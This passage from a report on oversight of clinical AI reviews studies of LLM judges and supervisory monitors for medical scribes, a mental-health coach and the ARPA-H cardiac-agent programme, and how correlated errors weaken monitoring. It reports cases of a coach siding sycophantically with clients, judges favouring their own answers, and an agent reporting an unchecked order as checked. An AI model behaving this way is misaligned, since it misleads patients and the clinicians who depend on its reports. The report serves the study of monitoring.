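Most of the statements on which VeriFact and the clinicians agree are plainly right. A monitor that approved every statement would also agree with the clinicians on those, but it would catch no errors.

The experts agreed much less about possible errors. When at least one of the three clinicians labelled a claim in an AI-written summary as unsupported, agreement was only 34%. The figure is low partly because a single objection was enough to include a claim, but clinicians were still seldom unanimous that something was wrong. Some will accept "cardiomyopathy" for a patient with extensive heart problems, while others will insist that the word appear in the patient's record. A monitor can't score well on such claims, and its score depends partly on which clinicians the researchers recruited.

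A consensus can also be wrong. Three busy readers may all overlook a contradiction deep in a long record, and a monitor that finds it will be marked wrong. Agreement scores also give the same weight to a wrong dose as to a wrong date.

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, tried to make expert judgement more explicit in a study of Hyperscribe, Canvas Medical's AI scribe. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for 823 patient encounters, two for each. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, such as recording a new treatment plan, and a language model decides how far a note meets each one. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a third rubric for every encounter. The researchers then used the rubrics to rank ten notes per encounter from each of seven versions of the scribe.

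They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of notes in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means the two rankings put 71% of pairs in the same order.

| Median tau | First four versions | Last three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians' rubrics | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.43 |
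| A clinician's rubric and o3's | 0.34 to 0.44 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

For the later versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did. But about two-thirds of o3's gain relative to clinicians came from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other. The later notes were better, with median scores around 95% instead of 84%, which left fewer real differences to rank. Shah and colleagues call this ceiling compression. They attribute the rest of the gain to improvement in o3's rubrics, but they seem to have used the same o3 rubrics throughout, so a change in the notes seems more likely.

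The same kind of language model also did all the scoring, so the "clinician" rankings are a model's application of clinicians' criteria. The researchers kept a clinician's rubric only if it reliably scored that clinician's favourite note above their least favourite, and 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics passed. This selection largely explains the median gap of 83 percentage points between favourite and least favourite notes.

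The study's evidence on cost is stronger. A clinician's rubric cost about $29.50 and one from o3 about two cents, so a developer could afford to test every new version of a scribe on hundreds of encounters. Shah and colleagues describe their result as one about "ranking behavior, not clinical equivalence", and the best of ten notes may still contain a dangerous error. They measured only how faithfully the notes recorded the visit. Canvas Medical funded the work and employed or contracted several of the researchers.

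### Planted errors

Planting errors avoids much of the dispute over what counts as wrong, because the researchers know what they changed. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, introduced one error into each of a set of AI answers to medical questions, then scored the original and altered versions with the same rubric. Clinicians judged about 80% of a sample of these errors serious enough to change a diagnosis or treatment. On all three benchmarks, the two versions most often got the same score. On the benchmark with the best result, the original beat the altered answer about 60% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

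The rubrics caught errors mainly when a criterion named the fact that had changed. Wrong doses were among the errors they missed most, because a rubric's author can't list every number that might be wrong. Farrow and colleagues also tried checking claims one at a time against search results, using 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally. This caught about 78% of the planted errors but also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody established how many of those flags were justified, but a monitor that flags more than half of all answers would save clinicians little work.

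*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) compares models with doctors on a public benchmark of medical notes, each either correct or containing one planted error. The doctors' results come from the benchmark's creators.

| Notes classified correctly | Exam-style cases | Real hospital notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, standard instructions | 72.0% | 57.6% |
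| GPT-5, optimised instructions | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Doctor 1 | 81.3% | 76.0% |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9% | 77.2% |

With better instructions, GPT-5 matched the better doctor on the exam-style cases but stayed behind both doctors on hospital notes. The tested version of GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and current models may well do better. The effect of the instructions is likely to remain relevant, because a vendor could turn a useful monitor into a poor one, or the reverse, by changing a few paragraphs of hidden text without changing the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, likewise reports that models used as judges are sensitive to how their instructions are worded and may be too lenient towards models from their own family.

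Accuracy alone can't show whether a judge can tell good notes from bad. If half the notes contain an error, a judge that flags every note will find every error and get an F1 score of 0.67, which looks respectable. (F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are right.) Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, therefore counted a model as successful only if it flagged the faulty version of a note and passed the corrected one. Tossing a coin for each note would succeed on 25% of pairs. Thirteen of the 15 open models they tested did worse than that on average, and GPT-5 mini, tested on one of the four sets, succeeded on 42%.

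The open models matter because hospitals can run them without sending patient data to an outside company, but most were small and none had special training for the task. They were better at locating a possible error than at judging whether it was one. When a model flagged both the correct and the faulty version of an exam-style case, it had usually quoted the sentence that contained the error in the faulty version. Doctors could make some use of this if the monitor highlighted the sentence and left them to decide whether it was wrong.

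### Information missing from the note

The scribe also left out that the patient on metoprolol had been skipping the evening tablets. A judge that checks the note claim by claim would miss this omission, because the note contains no claim about the skipped tablets.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of consultation notes that differed by one planted error and tested eight simple designs for a language-model judge on nearly all of them. The best overall design gave the flawed note the lower score in about 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 63% when it was an omission. When the judges saw one note at a time, as they would in practice, none of the eight designs could usefully identify the notes with omissions. Asking the judges explicitly about missing information made them flag more notes, both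 faulty and complete.

Reversing the procedure helped. The software first lists the facts that the transcript establishes and then looks for each one in the note, which turns a vague question about what is missing into a series of specific ones. Fox and colleagues tested two versions, one that checks each fact separately and one that does everything in a single request to the model. Suppose 150 of a clinic's 1,000 notes leave out a fact that belongs in them. At the rates in the study, the clinic could expect roughly this:

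| | Separate checks | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions caught | 37 | 55 |
| Omissions missed | 113 | 95 |
| Complete notes flagged | 23 | 53 |

Both methods produce a manageable number of false alarms but miss most omissions. The single request costs about a tenth as much as the separate checks, but the separate checks show which fact is missing. Both methods fail when a fact is missing from one part of the note but appears in another. The alarm thresholds did not give the same results on real notes from commercial scribes, so a hospital would have to validate both the monitor and the tool it monitors locally.

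Fox and colleagues report that physicians in the patient-message study missed most omissions and most other errors, catching both at about the same rate. A clinic that uses an LLM judge might therefore reasonably tell its doctors to concentrate on omissions. Fox's contact address is at Composo, which runs LLM judges and so has an interest in the remedy, but the study also tested Composo's existing judge, which did hardly better than chance on omissions.

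### 350,000 coaching conversations

Grow Therapy, an American company with a network of more than 25,000 mental health clinicians, has used automated monitors on a much larger scale to oversee the AI coach it offers patients between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations over ten months with people "on the loop", meaning that they supervised the system rather than approving each response.

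They divide the oversight into three layers. The first is design and testing before release. Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which tell it to support reflection and skills practice but not to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis. The company then tests each new version on simulated clients. One asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals taking extra doses of a prescribed drug. An LLM judge scores these conversations, and outside specialists try to trick the coach into breaking its rules.

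During a real conversation, a separate language model reads each message from the client for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence at home or a medical emergency. For a lesser concern, the system checks on the client's safety and suggests support. For a serious one, it pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line number and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

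After the conversation, another model scores it for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and social workers review a selection of conversations. They prioritize safety alerts, sample low-scoring or very long conversations more heavily, and also read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

These reviews uncovered two faults. The safety monitor was unnecessarily sending people with symptoms of panic to crisis services, so the company adjusted the monitor's thresholds. The coach was also siding with clients in their quarrels with other people, apparently because it retained too much of the client's account from earlier messages, so the company shortened the coach's memory. Scult and colleagues report that both changes worked but give no figures. Human reviewers found both problems, even though one of the automated scores was meant to detect excessive agreement,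 which is a good reason for people to keep reading conversations that no monitor has flagged.

The main result is that reviewers confirmed problems in flagged conversations at about four times the rate in unflagged ones. The monitor is clearly doing better than chance. But four times could mean 80% against 20%, or 4% against 1%. The share of all problems it catches also depends on the share of conversations it flags, f:

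share of problems caught = 4f ÷ (1 + 3f)

If the monitor flags 5% of conversations, it catches about 17% of the problems. To catch half, it would have to flag 20%, or about 70,000 conversations. Scult and colleagues write that the monitor captured a "substantial proportion" of quality concerns, but they don't report how many conversations it flagged or how many conversations people reviewed.

The company validated the LLM judge by comparing its scores with clinicians' ratings of sampled conversations, but the article doesn't report how closely they agreed. It also doesn't report how many clients in danger the safety monitor missed, which is the most important figure for such a system. A random sample of unflagged conversations could provide an estimate, but the sample would have to be very large if such cases are rare.

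Scult and colleagues argue that clinicians can't feasibly review every response at this scale. That is surely true of approving responses in advance, since a client who writes at midnight can't wait until morning for each reply. Reading conversations afterwards is more manageable. At five minutes each, reading them all would take nearly 30,000 hours, or a little over an hour per clinician in the network over the ten months, though clinicians might not stay attentive.

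Three of the five researchers work for Grow Therapy, one advises it, and the other collaborates with it on research. The article is a useful account of how such a system works, but the researchers have an interest in its success.

### Agents that look for unfairness

Language models can also help check whether a tool works equally well for different groups of patients. In *Ablation Study of a Fairness Auditing Agentic System*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) built two AI agents to plan such audits for models that predict colorectal cancer in people under 50. One agent searches medical articles for groups who get late diagnoses or worse care. The other uses those findings to recommend which groups to compare and how. For this cancer, a sensible recommendation would be to compare the share of cases the model misses in Black, Hispanic and white patients.

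The researchers scored the agents by how closely their text resembled statements that experts had approved. Access to the articles raised the largest model's average similarity for the first task from 0.79 to 0.83, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. But text can score high even if it names the wrong group. The agents never examined a working prediction model, so the study can't show that they would find a biased one. The agents might save a hospital some time in planning an audit, but its staff would still have to carry it out.

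### From agreement to harm prevented

Nearly all these studies measure whether a monitor agrees with raters or finds an error that researchers planted. A patient benefits only if the error would have caused harm, the monitor flags it in time, somebody corrects it, and nobody would have noticed it otherwise.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 notes contain an error that will hurt someone unless a doctor corrects it. Doctors working alone catch a third of them, or about three. A monitor flags six of the ten, and doctors correct 80% of those. If they still catch a third of the other four, they correct about six errors in total, so the monitor prevents only about three additional injuries despite flagging six dangerous errors. If the doctors stop checking unflagged notes carefully and miss all the errors in them, the monitor prevents only between one and two additional injuries.

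Grow Therapy reports that clients' language became more hopeful in 62% of conversations. A language model made that assessment. There was no comparison group, and people may feel better after writing about a problem to anyone. The article doesn't report whether fewer clients harmed themselves. The Kenyan trial of AI support showed that better records don't guarantee better health.

A convincing test would randomly assign clinics to use the same scribe with or without a monitor, then measure how many wrong doses reached patients, how many treatments doctors had to reverse and how much time staff spent on alarms. None of these studies attempted such a test, which would need many clinics because serious errors are uncommon.

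A monitor's access to evidence matters more when an AI system acts instead of writing. An agent might order potassium without checking the patient's potassium level, then report the order just as it would have if it had checked. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted faults of this kind in simulated work on patient records. Language-model judges that saw only the agent's final answer couldn't detect faults that left the answer unchanged, and they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct runs. When the judges could also see the agent's actions and the data it received from the record, they detected most of the faults and wrongly flagged about 7% of the correct runs.

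## A supervisory agent for AI that treats patients

A doctor can delete a wrong dose from a draft note before it does any harm. But if an AI agent changes a prescription directly, the patient may take the wrong dose before any doctor notices. A monitor for such an agent therefore has to catch the error before the change takes effect.

It also has to judge each action in light of earlier ones. Doctors treat heart failure with four classes of drugs, which they start and gradually increase over months, checking kidney function, other blood results and blood pressure at each step. In *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026), Rahul Deo, whose company Atman Health is building an agent to do this, warns that a single wrong adjustment can put a patient in the emergency department with high potassium, a kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm.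 Whether an increase is safe depends partly on what the agent changed last month and whether anyone has tested the patient's blood since.

Too little treatment is also dangerous. Hodson reports that in major registries only about 1% of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the four classes. A monitor that blocked most dose increases would prevent some injuries but leave many patients undertreated.

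### The ADVOCATE programme

The US government is funding an attempt to build such a monitor. In January 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal agency that funds ambitious medical research, launched ADVOCATE, a programme to develop AI agents for people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) sets out the detailed requirements. Doctors would prescribe the agent, which would talk to patients between visits, draw on their health records and wearable devices, and change some prescriptions on its own.

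A separate supervisory agent would monitor the treating agent. It would assess the risk of each action, the urgency of the patient's condition, and the accuracy and certainty of the treating agent's reasoning. It would then let the action go ahead or send it to a clinician. If the treating agent's reasoning deteriorated, the supervisory agent would halt it and switch it to a "safe mode". ARPA-H wants clinicians to no longer have to approve every output before it affects a patient, but it still expects hospitals to require approval in high-risk situations.

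ARPA-H doesn't define the safe mode, and designing one may be difficult. If the supervisory agent halted the treating agent for 1,000 patients at once, many would be partway through a series of dose increases and due for blood tests. The hospital would need enough staff to take over their care at short notice.

In September 2026 ARPA-H announced the winning teams and a budget of $62.7 million over four years. Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc are developing agents that treat patients, and Stanford University is developing the supervisory agent. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the technology in health systems. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, expects the supervisory agent to be harder to build than the agents that treat patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

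ARPA-H requires developers to build and train the supervisory agent independently of the treating agents. But UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, says in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* that he and his co-founder are on Stanford's faculty. This link is a good reason to have an outside evaluator, though it doesn't mean Stanford's system will be lenient towards UpDoc's. ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to do the evaluation.

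### Three stages of checking

ARPA-H describes Stanford's design in one sentence, as a "compute-escalating" pipeline with three stages. It doesn't explain how they work, but their names suggest roughly the following:

- Outlier filtering compares an action with what is usual. A dose ten times the normal one would stand out. This takes little more than arithmetic.
- Rule-based screening looks up facts about the patient, such as the latest potassium result, and checks them against fixed conditions. The computing is still cheap, although experts have to write the rules and keep them up to date.
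- A deep-research auditing agent investigates the recommendation, presumably by reading the patient's record and searching medical guidelines, and gives a reason for its verdict on each claim. This probably means running a large language model many times over long documents, so it costs far more than the other stages.

The usual purpose of such a pipeline is to reserve the expensive stage for doubtful cases. Suppose the stages cost 0.01 cents, 0.1 cents and 50 cents per action. If 20% of actions reach the rules and 4% reach the auditing agent, the average cost in cents is:

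0.01 + (0.20 × 0.1) + (0.04 × 50) ≈ 2

Auditing every action would cost 25 times as much, but the auditing agent can't catch an error that never reaches it. If the cheaper stages send it 95% of the dangerous actions and it detects 95% of those, the system catches only about 90% of all dangerous actions.

Thorough auditing also takes time. ARPA-H wants the supervisory agent to respond in under a second by the end of the second year, but an AI agent that searches records and guidelines typically needs minutes. The system could hold a new prescription while the audit runs. A patient who asks whether chest pain can wait until morning needs an immediate answer, so the faster stages would probably have to check it without the audit.

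### The required performance

ARPA-H sets targets for both kinds of agent at the end of the first and second years. These are the most relevant ones:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisory agent** | | |
| Judging whether the treating agent is accurate | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Recognising high-quality treatment recommendations | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Judging urgency and the risk of an intervention | Over 90% | Over 97% |
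| Response time | Under 3 seconds | Under 1 second |
| **Treating agent** | | |
| Appropriate actions | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Serious error rate | Under 5% | Under 3% |

The solicitation doesn't define these percentages, and the definition matters. Suppose 3% of the treating agent's actions are seriously wrong and the rest are sound. If "over 95%" means the share of all actions that the supervisory agent judges correctly, an agent that approved everything would score 97% and pass.

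On a more demanding reading, the supervisory agent must catch 95% of the serious errors and approve 95% of the sound actions. Suppose a treating agent looks after 1,000 patients and takes two actions a month for each. It would make 60 serious errors a month. The supervisory agent would catch 57 of them and miss three, which could reach patients. It would also stop 97 sound actions. Clinicians would review about 150 alerts a month instead of 2,000 actions, and more than a third of the alerts would be justified.

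### UpDoc's rules

UpDoc puts the check inside the treating system. ARPA-H says that a language model will talk to the patient and that a separate set of rules written by clinicians will check every proposed action against approved protocols before the system carries it out. Atman Health's design is similar, with more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria outside the language model.

UpDoc already sells a related product, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA cleared it in December 2025. The doctor sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the method of adjustment. The software then calculates each dose within those limits, without the doctor having to approve it. Vakili describes this as giving permission in advance: "I've neatly bounded what it's allowed to do".

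Fixed rules are useful as a safeguard because they give the same answer every time, a doctor can read them, and they check every action. If a language model hallucinates a dose of 500 units, a rule that limits doses to 50 blocks it.

But rules can give a wrong answer if they start from wrong facts. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, published by the consultancy Innolitics, regulatory consultant Shrestha (2026) points out that the language model could misunderstand a meal, miss a symptom of low blood sugar or record the wrong unit, and the rules would then calculate a dose from the error. According to Innolitics, the insulin product has some protection against this, as it blocks dose increases when a patient reports new symptoms or the data fall outside the protocol.

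The evidence from patients is encouraging but indirect. Vakili says 81% of patients who had an AI system adjusting their insulin got their blood sugar under control in a two-month randomised trial at Stanford, compared with about 25% of those who had ordinary care. The trial tested an earlier research system, not UpDoc's product, and the company's application to the FDA included no clinical testing. Vakili also says doctors still double-check the product in use, so its use hasn't yet shown that rules alone are enough. Treating heart failure will be harder to reduce to rules than adjusting insulin, since it involves several drugs that affect one another.

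### A doctor watching every conversation

A hospital can instead have a doctor supervise the AI live. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tried this with AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients and suggests possible diagnoses. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients at a Boston primary care practice chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. An internal medicine physician watched each conversation through a shared screen, unseen by the patient.

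The supervising doctors had instructions to stop a conversation if they saw a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the chat, or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. The official number of safety stops was zero, but doctors added or corrected something in three conversations (3%). One checked for symptoms of a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

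A hundred conversations are too few to rule out rare dangers. If 3% of conversations needed to be stopped, about one in 20 samples of 100 would still contain none. The supervisors also decided what counted as dangerous, so if one of them overlooked a problem, the study would record no stop. The researchers did not plant errors to test whether supervisors would notice them.

AMIE did well at diagnosis but didn't treat anyone. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor, and its first suggestion was right for 55. It also generated management plans, but the researchers kept them from patients and their doctors. Other physicians later compared these plans with the doctors' own and found no significant difference in safety, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

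This kind of supervision requires a physician throughout every conversation, so it can't relieve a shortage of doctors. Brodeur and colleagues mention a less demanding arrangement for another chatbot, Alan Health's Mo, in which a physician rates each reply within 15 minutes. That would often be soon enough for a change of tablets, but someone would still have to review every message.

### One dose increase under all three designs

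A hypothetical 74-year-old woman with heart failure takes 25 mg of spironolactone a day. The drug can raise potassium, particularly in people with weak kidneys, and very high potassium can stop the heart. Her estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function that is usually above 90 in healthy young adults, has fallen from 62 to 48 to 36 in four months. Her potassium has risen from 4.4 to 4.9 millimoles per litre.

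She is still breathless, so the AI agent proposes doubling the dose. Her clinic's protocol permits an increase if her eGFR is at least 30 and her potassium is no higher than 5.0. She has also told the agent that she now takes ibuprofen for a sore knee. Ibuprofen can damage the kidneys and raise potassium further. Some loss of kidney function is common with heart failure drugs and isn't always a reason to stop them. But with a fall this steep, the agent should keep the dose unchanged and ask a clinician to review her.

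Stanford's outlier filter might well not flag the increase, because 50 mg is a common dose and her latest results are not extreme for someone with heart failure. The rules would pass it too if they used only her latest results. A rule about how fast her eGFR is falling, or about combining spironolactone with ibuprofen, would catch the problem. The auditing agent would have a good chance of noticing both, but only if the earlier stages sent it her case. It could also miss the problem if it checked each claim separately, because every claim behind the recommendation is true (she is breathless, her eGFR is above 30 and her potassium is below 5.0) even though the increase is a bad idea.

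UpDoc's design would check the increase before it took effect, and would stop it if her recorded eGFR were 28 and the protocol's limit were 30. At an eGFR of 36, it would allow the increase unless the clinicians had also written a rule about rapid decline. It could also miss the ibuprofen, because a rule against the combination would not trigger if the language model recorded the drug only as "something for her knee".

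A physician watching the conversation would probably recognise the danger of ibuprofen at once. But AMIE was not connected to the clinic's health records, and the supervisors were told to judge potential harm from the conversation. If the same were true here and the patient didn't mention her kidneys or the ibuprofen, the physician might have no reason to object. The agent might also propose the increase overnight, when a new blood result arrived, with no conversation to watch.

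Now suppose she is already taking 50 mg, her next test shows a potassium of 5.9, and the treating agent does nothing. A system that checks only proposed actions would miss this, much as an LLM judge can't grade a sentence that a scribe left out. ARPA-H requires the supervisory agent to assess the risk of inaction, so Stanford will need a way to look for patients for whom the treating agent has failed to act.

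### Tests planned until 2029

Nobody seems to have published results from Stanford's supervisory agent or from UpDoc's rules for heart failure. In early December 2026 the programme's official page, ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE*, listed no results and still described what the agents would do. There also seems to have been no independent criticism of the programme since the awards. Manesh Patel, who leads Duke's part of the work, says in a statement from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI) that AI is reshaping medicine "with great promise but little proof".

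If the contracts run from September 2026, an outside evaluator will first test the agents on simulated patients around June 2027. A year later, the evaluator will compare the treating agents with cardiologists by having people interact with both. Developers of the treating agents must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of their awards, and trials in health systems would then run until about the end of 2029.

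ARPA-H plans to drop weaker teams during the program. It has three teams developing treating agents but only one, Stanford's, developing a supervisory agent, so it has no obvious replacement if Stanford's system doesn't perform well enough.

The hospital trials will randomly assign patients to the AI agent or to usual care. They should show whether the whole system helps patients, but not how much of the benefit comes from the supervisory agent, because no group will have the treating agent without it. Such a group would be hard to justify ethically. Kaiser Permanente plans to run the agents silently, in shadow mode. Researchers could test the supervisory agent more safely then, by planting unsafe doses and counting how many it stops.

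## Whether the monitor makes the same mistakes

A monitor that is right on 95% of outputs can still give little protection if the 5% it gets wrong are mostly ones the primary model also gets wrong. So the third premise of the argument for monitors is that their mistakes are independent enough of the primary model's.

### Independence and correlation

Two systems' errors are independent if a mistake by one on a particular case doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong. They are positively correlated if it makes a mistake by the other more likely. The correlation, ρ, is 0 for independent errors. For two systems with the same error rate, it is 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases. If the primary model is wrong with probability p₁ and the monitor with probability p₂, the chance that both are wrong is:

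p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose both systems do the same yes-or-no task, each is wrong 5% of the time, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever it disagrees. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. At a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 0.0025 + (0.5 × 0.0475), or about 2.6%, more than ten times as high. Over 10,000 outputs, 500 of them wrong, the monitor would do roughly this:

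| Correlation | Both wrong | Errors flagged | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 475 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 356 | 144 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 237 | 263 |
| 0.75 | 3.8% | 119 | 381 |

The monitor is 95% accurate in every row, so a hospital can learn very little about its value from accuracy alone. The hospital has to run both systems on the same cases, with known answers, and count how many of the primary model's errors the monitor repeats. This takes a lot of cases. If the primary model makes 50 errors and the monitor repeats 50% of them, the margin of error on that percentage is about 14 percentage points.

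When a task has more than two possible answers, the AI tool and the monitor can give different wrong answers, and a monitor that compares answers will still raise an alarm. If both give the same wrong answer, the monitor will miss the error, which is dangerous.

### What the brain-bleed counts show

In the Stanford test, all five monitoring models agreed with 138 of the commercial detector's 592 errors, about 23%. If each model had independently repeated an error half the time, all five would have repeated the same error in about 3% of cases (0.5⁵), or 18 scans.

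The half is only an illustration, though. If five independent models each repeated an error three-quarters of the time, all five would repeat it about 24% of the time, so the 23% doesn't prove correlation by itself. But those models would all find a bleed that the detector had missed only 0.1% of the time. The preprint's figures imply that the five real models all found about a fifth of these bleeds, and they all missed 22%. For five independent models, the product of those two shares can't exceed 0.1%, whatever their error rates. Here it is about 4%, so the models clearly tend to succeed and fail together.

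These counts don't show why, because five models with nothing in common could produce the same pattern if some of the missed bleeds were fairly plain and others nearly invisible. Fang and colleagues trained all five on the same public dataset, and they don't know whether the commercial detector's maker used it too. They also monitored an open-source detector, training the detector on one half of the dataset and the monitor on the other, and got similar results. But both halves came from the same competition, so this was a weak test of whether different data would help.

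### How often language models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

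Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each one only with models from other developers. Their measure of similarity corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right 81% of the time, so they will agree at least that often. The formula subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone, so a high score means the models make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues worry that as errors get harder to spot, people will rely more on AI to check AI, while the models' errors become more alike. The models they tested are now old, and the study covered only multiple-choice questions.

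Adding more monitors helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the equivalent number of independent judges:

9 ÷ [1 + (8 × 0.39)] ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' errors are debatable.

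Multiple-choice tests may also make shared failure look rarer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares 67 models on a set of hard science questions, among other tasks. When the questions were multiple-choice, almost every one was answered correctly by at least one model. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, there were some questions that every model got wrong. Clinical notes and advice are much more like these written answers.

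### Shared errors on medical questions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, gave nine leading models 2,005 decisions about cancer care. None of the nine was right on 42% of them. The decisions included 419 published cases in which the answer counted as correct was whatever the treating doctor had done. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so a model could be marked wrong for giving standard advice. On the other 1,586 decisions, which were based on treatment guidelines, the figure was still 36%. The models didn't necessarily all give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers might have flagged some of these decisions, but no model could have supplied the correct answer.

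Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, report a similar pattern in 32 difficult cases from real practice, where systems from different vendors missed the same findings and arrived at the same wrong plans.

Some evidence suggests that different models make different mistakes. *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* tested three models on 233 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 tended to fail on different ones. But they made only 17 errors between them, which is too few to say much about overlap. The questions were also fairly easy for the models, and errors on an easy test may be more random than errors on a hard one.

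Repeating a question to the same model is an even weaker check. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, asked a small model a set of medical exam questions, eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and were wrong on 100 of them. On a harder, expert-level test, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary, would be zero in all these cases.

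### Judges that favour similar models

An LLM judge reads an answer instead of producing its own, but it can still make the same mistakes as the primary model. If the judge has learned an outdated dose as correct, it will approve a note that contains it. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

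Goel and colleagues had nine AI models judge other models' written answers without a reference answer. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for the models' real accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%. The study shows a correlation, and the researchers say they can't establish that similarity causes the higher marks.

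Current models show a related bias towards their own answers to medical questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models each answered 620 questions from practising American doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models ranked it. The bias ranged from 0.32 positions for one of the Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the models' names slightly reduced the bias, so the models were probably responding to something in the answers, such as their style or kind of reasoning.

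Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't yet show how much any of the rankings differ from clinical opinion. Ranking eight answers is also a different task from stopping a dangerous one.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to what a monitor does. Six models checked answers to questions about medical scans and slides. When they checked their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. Each model then checked the wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had produced them. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. These were small open models, and larger ones may accept fewer errors, but the study is a good reason not to let the same model write a note and approve it.

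### Why different models fail on the same cases

One cause is shared training data. Developers use much of the same public text, so an outdated recommendation that appears on thousands of web pages can end up in models from several companies. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* adds that models of the same family tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge, so a judge may miss errors that come from a gap it shares with the model it is checking.

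Two products may also contain the same base model, the general model a developer adapts for a particular job. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models picked the same wrong option on 97% of the questions both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one was built from a close relative of the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong option more than 99% of the time, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A hospital that buys a scribe from one company and a monitor from another should ask both which base model they use.

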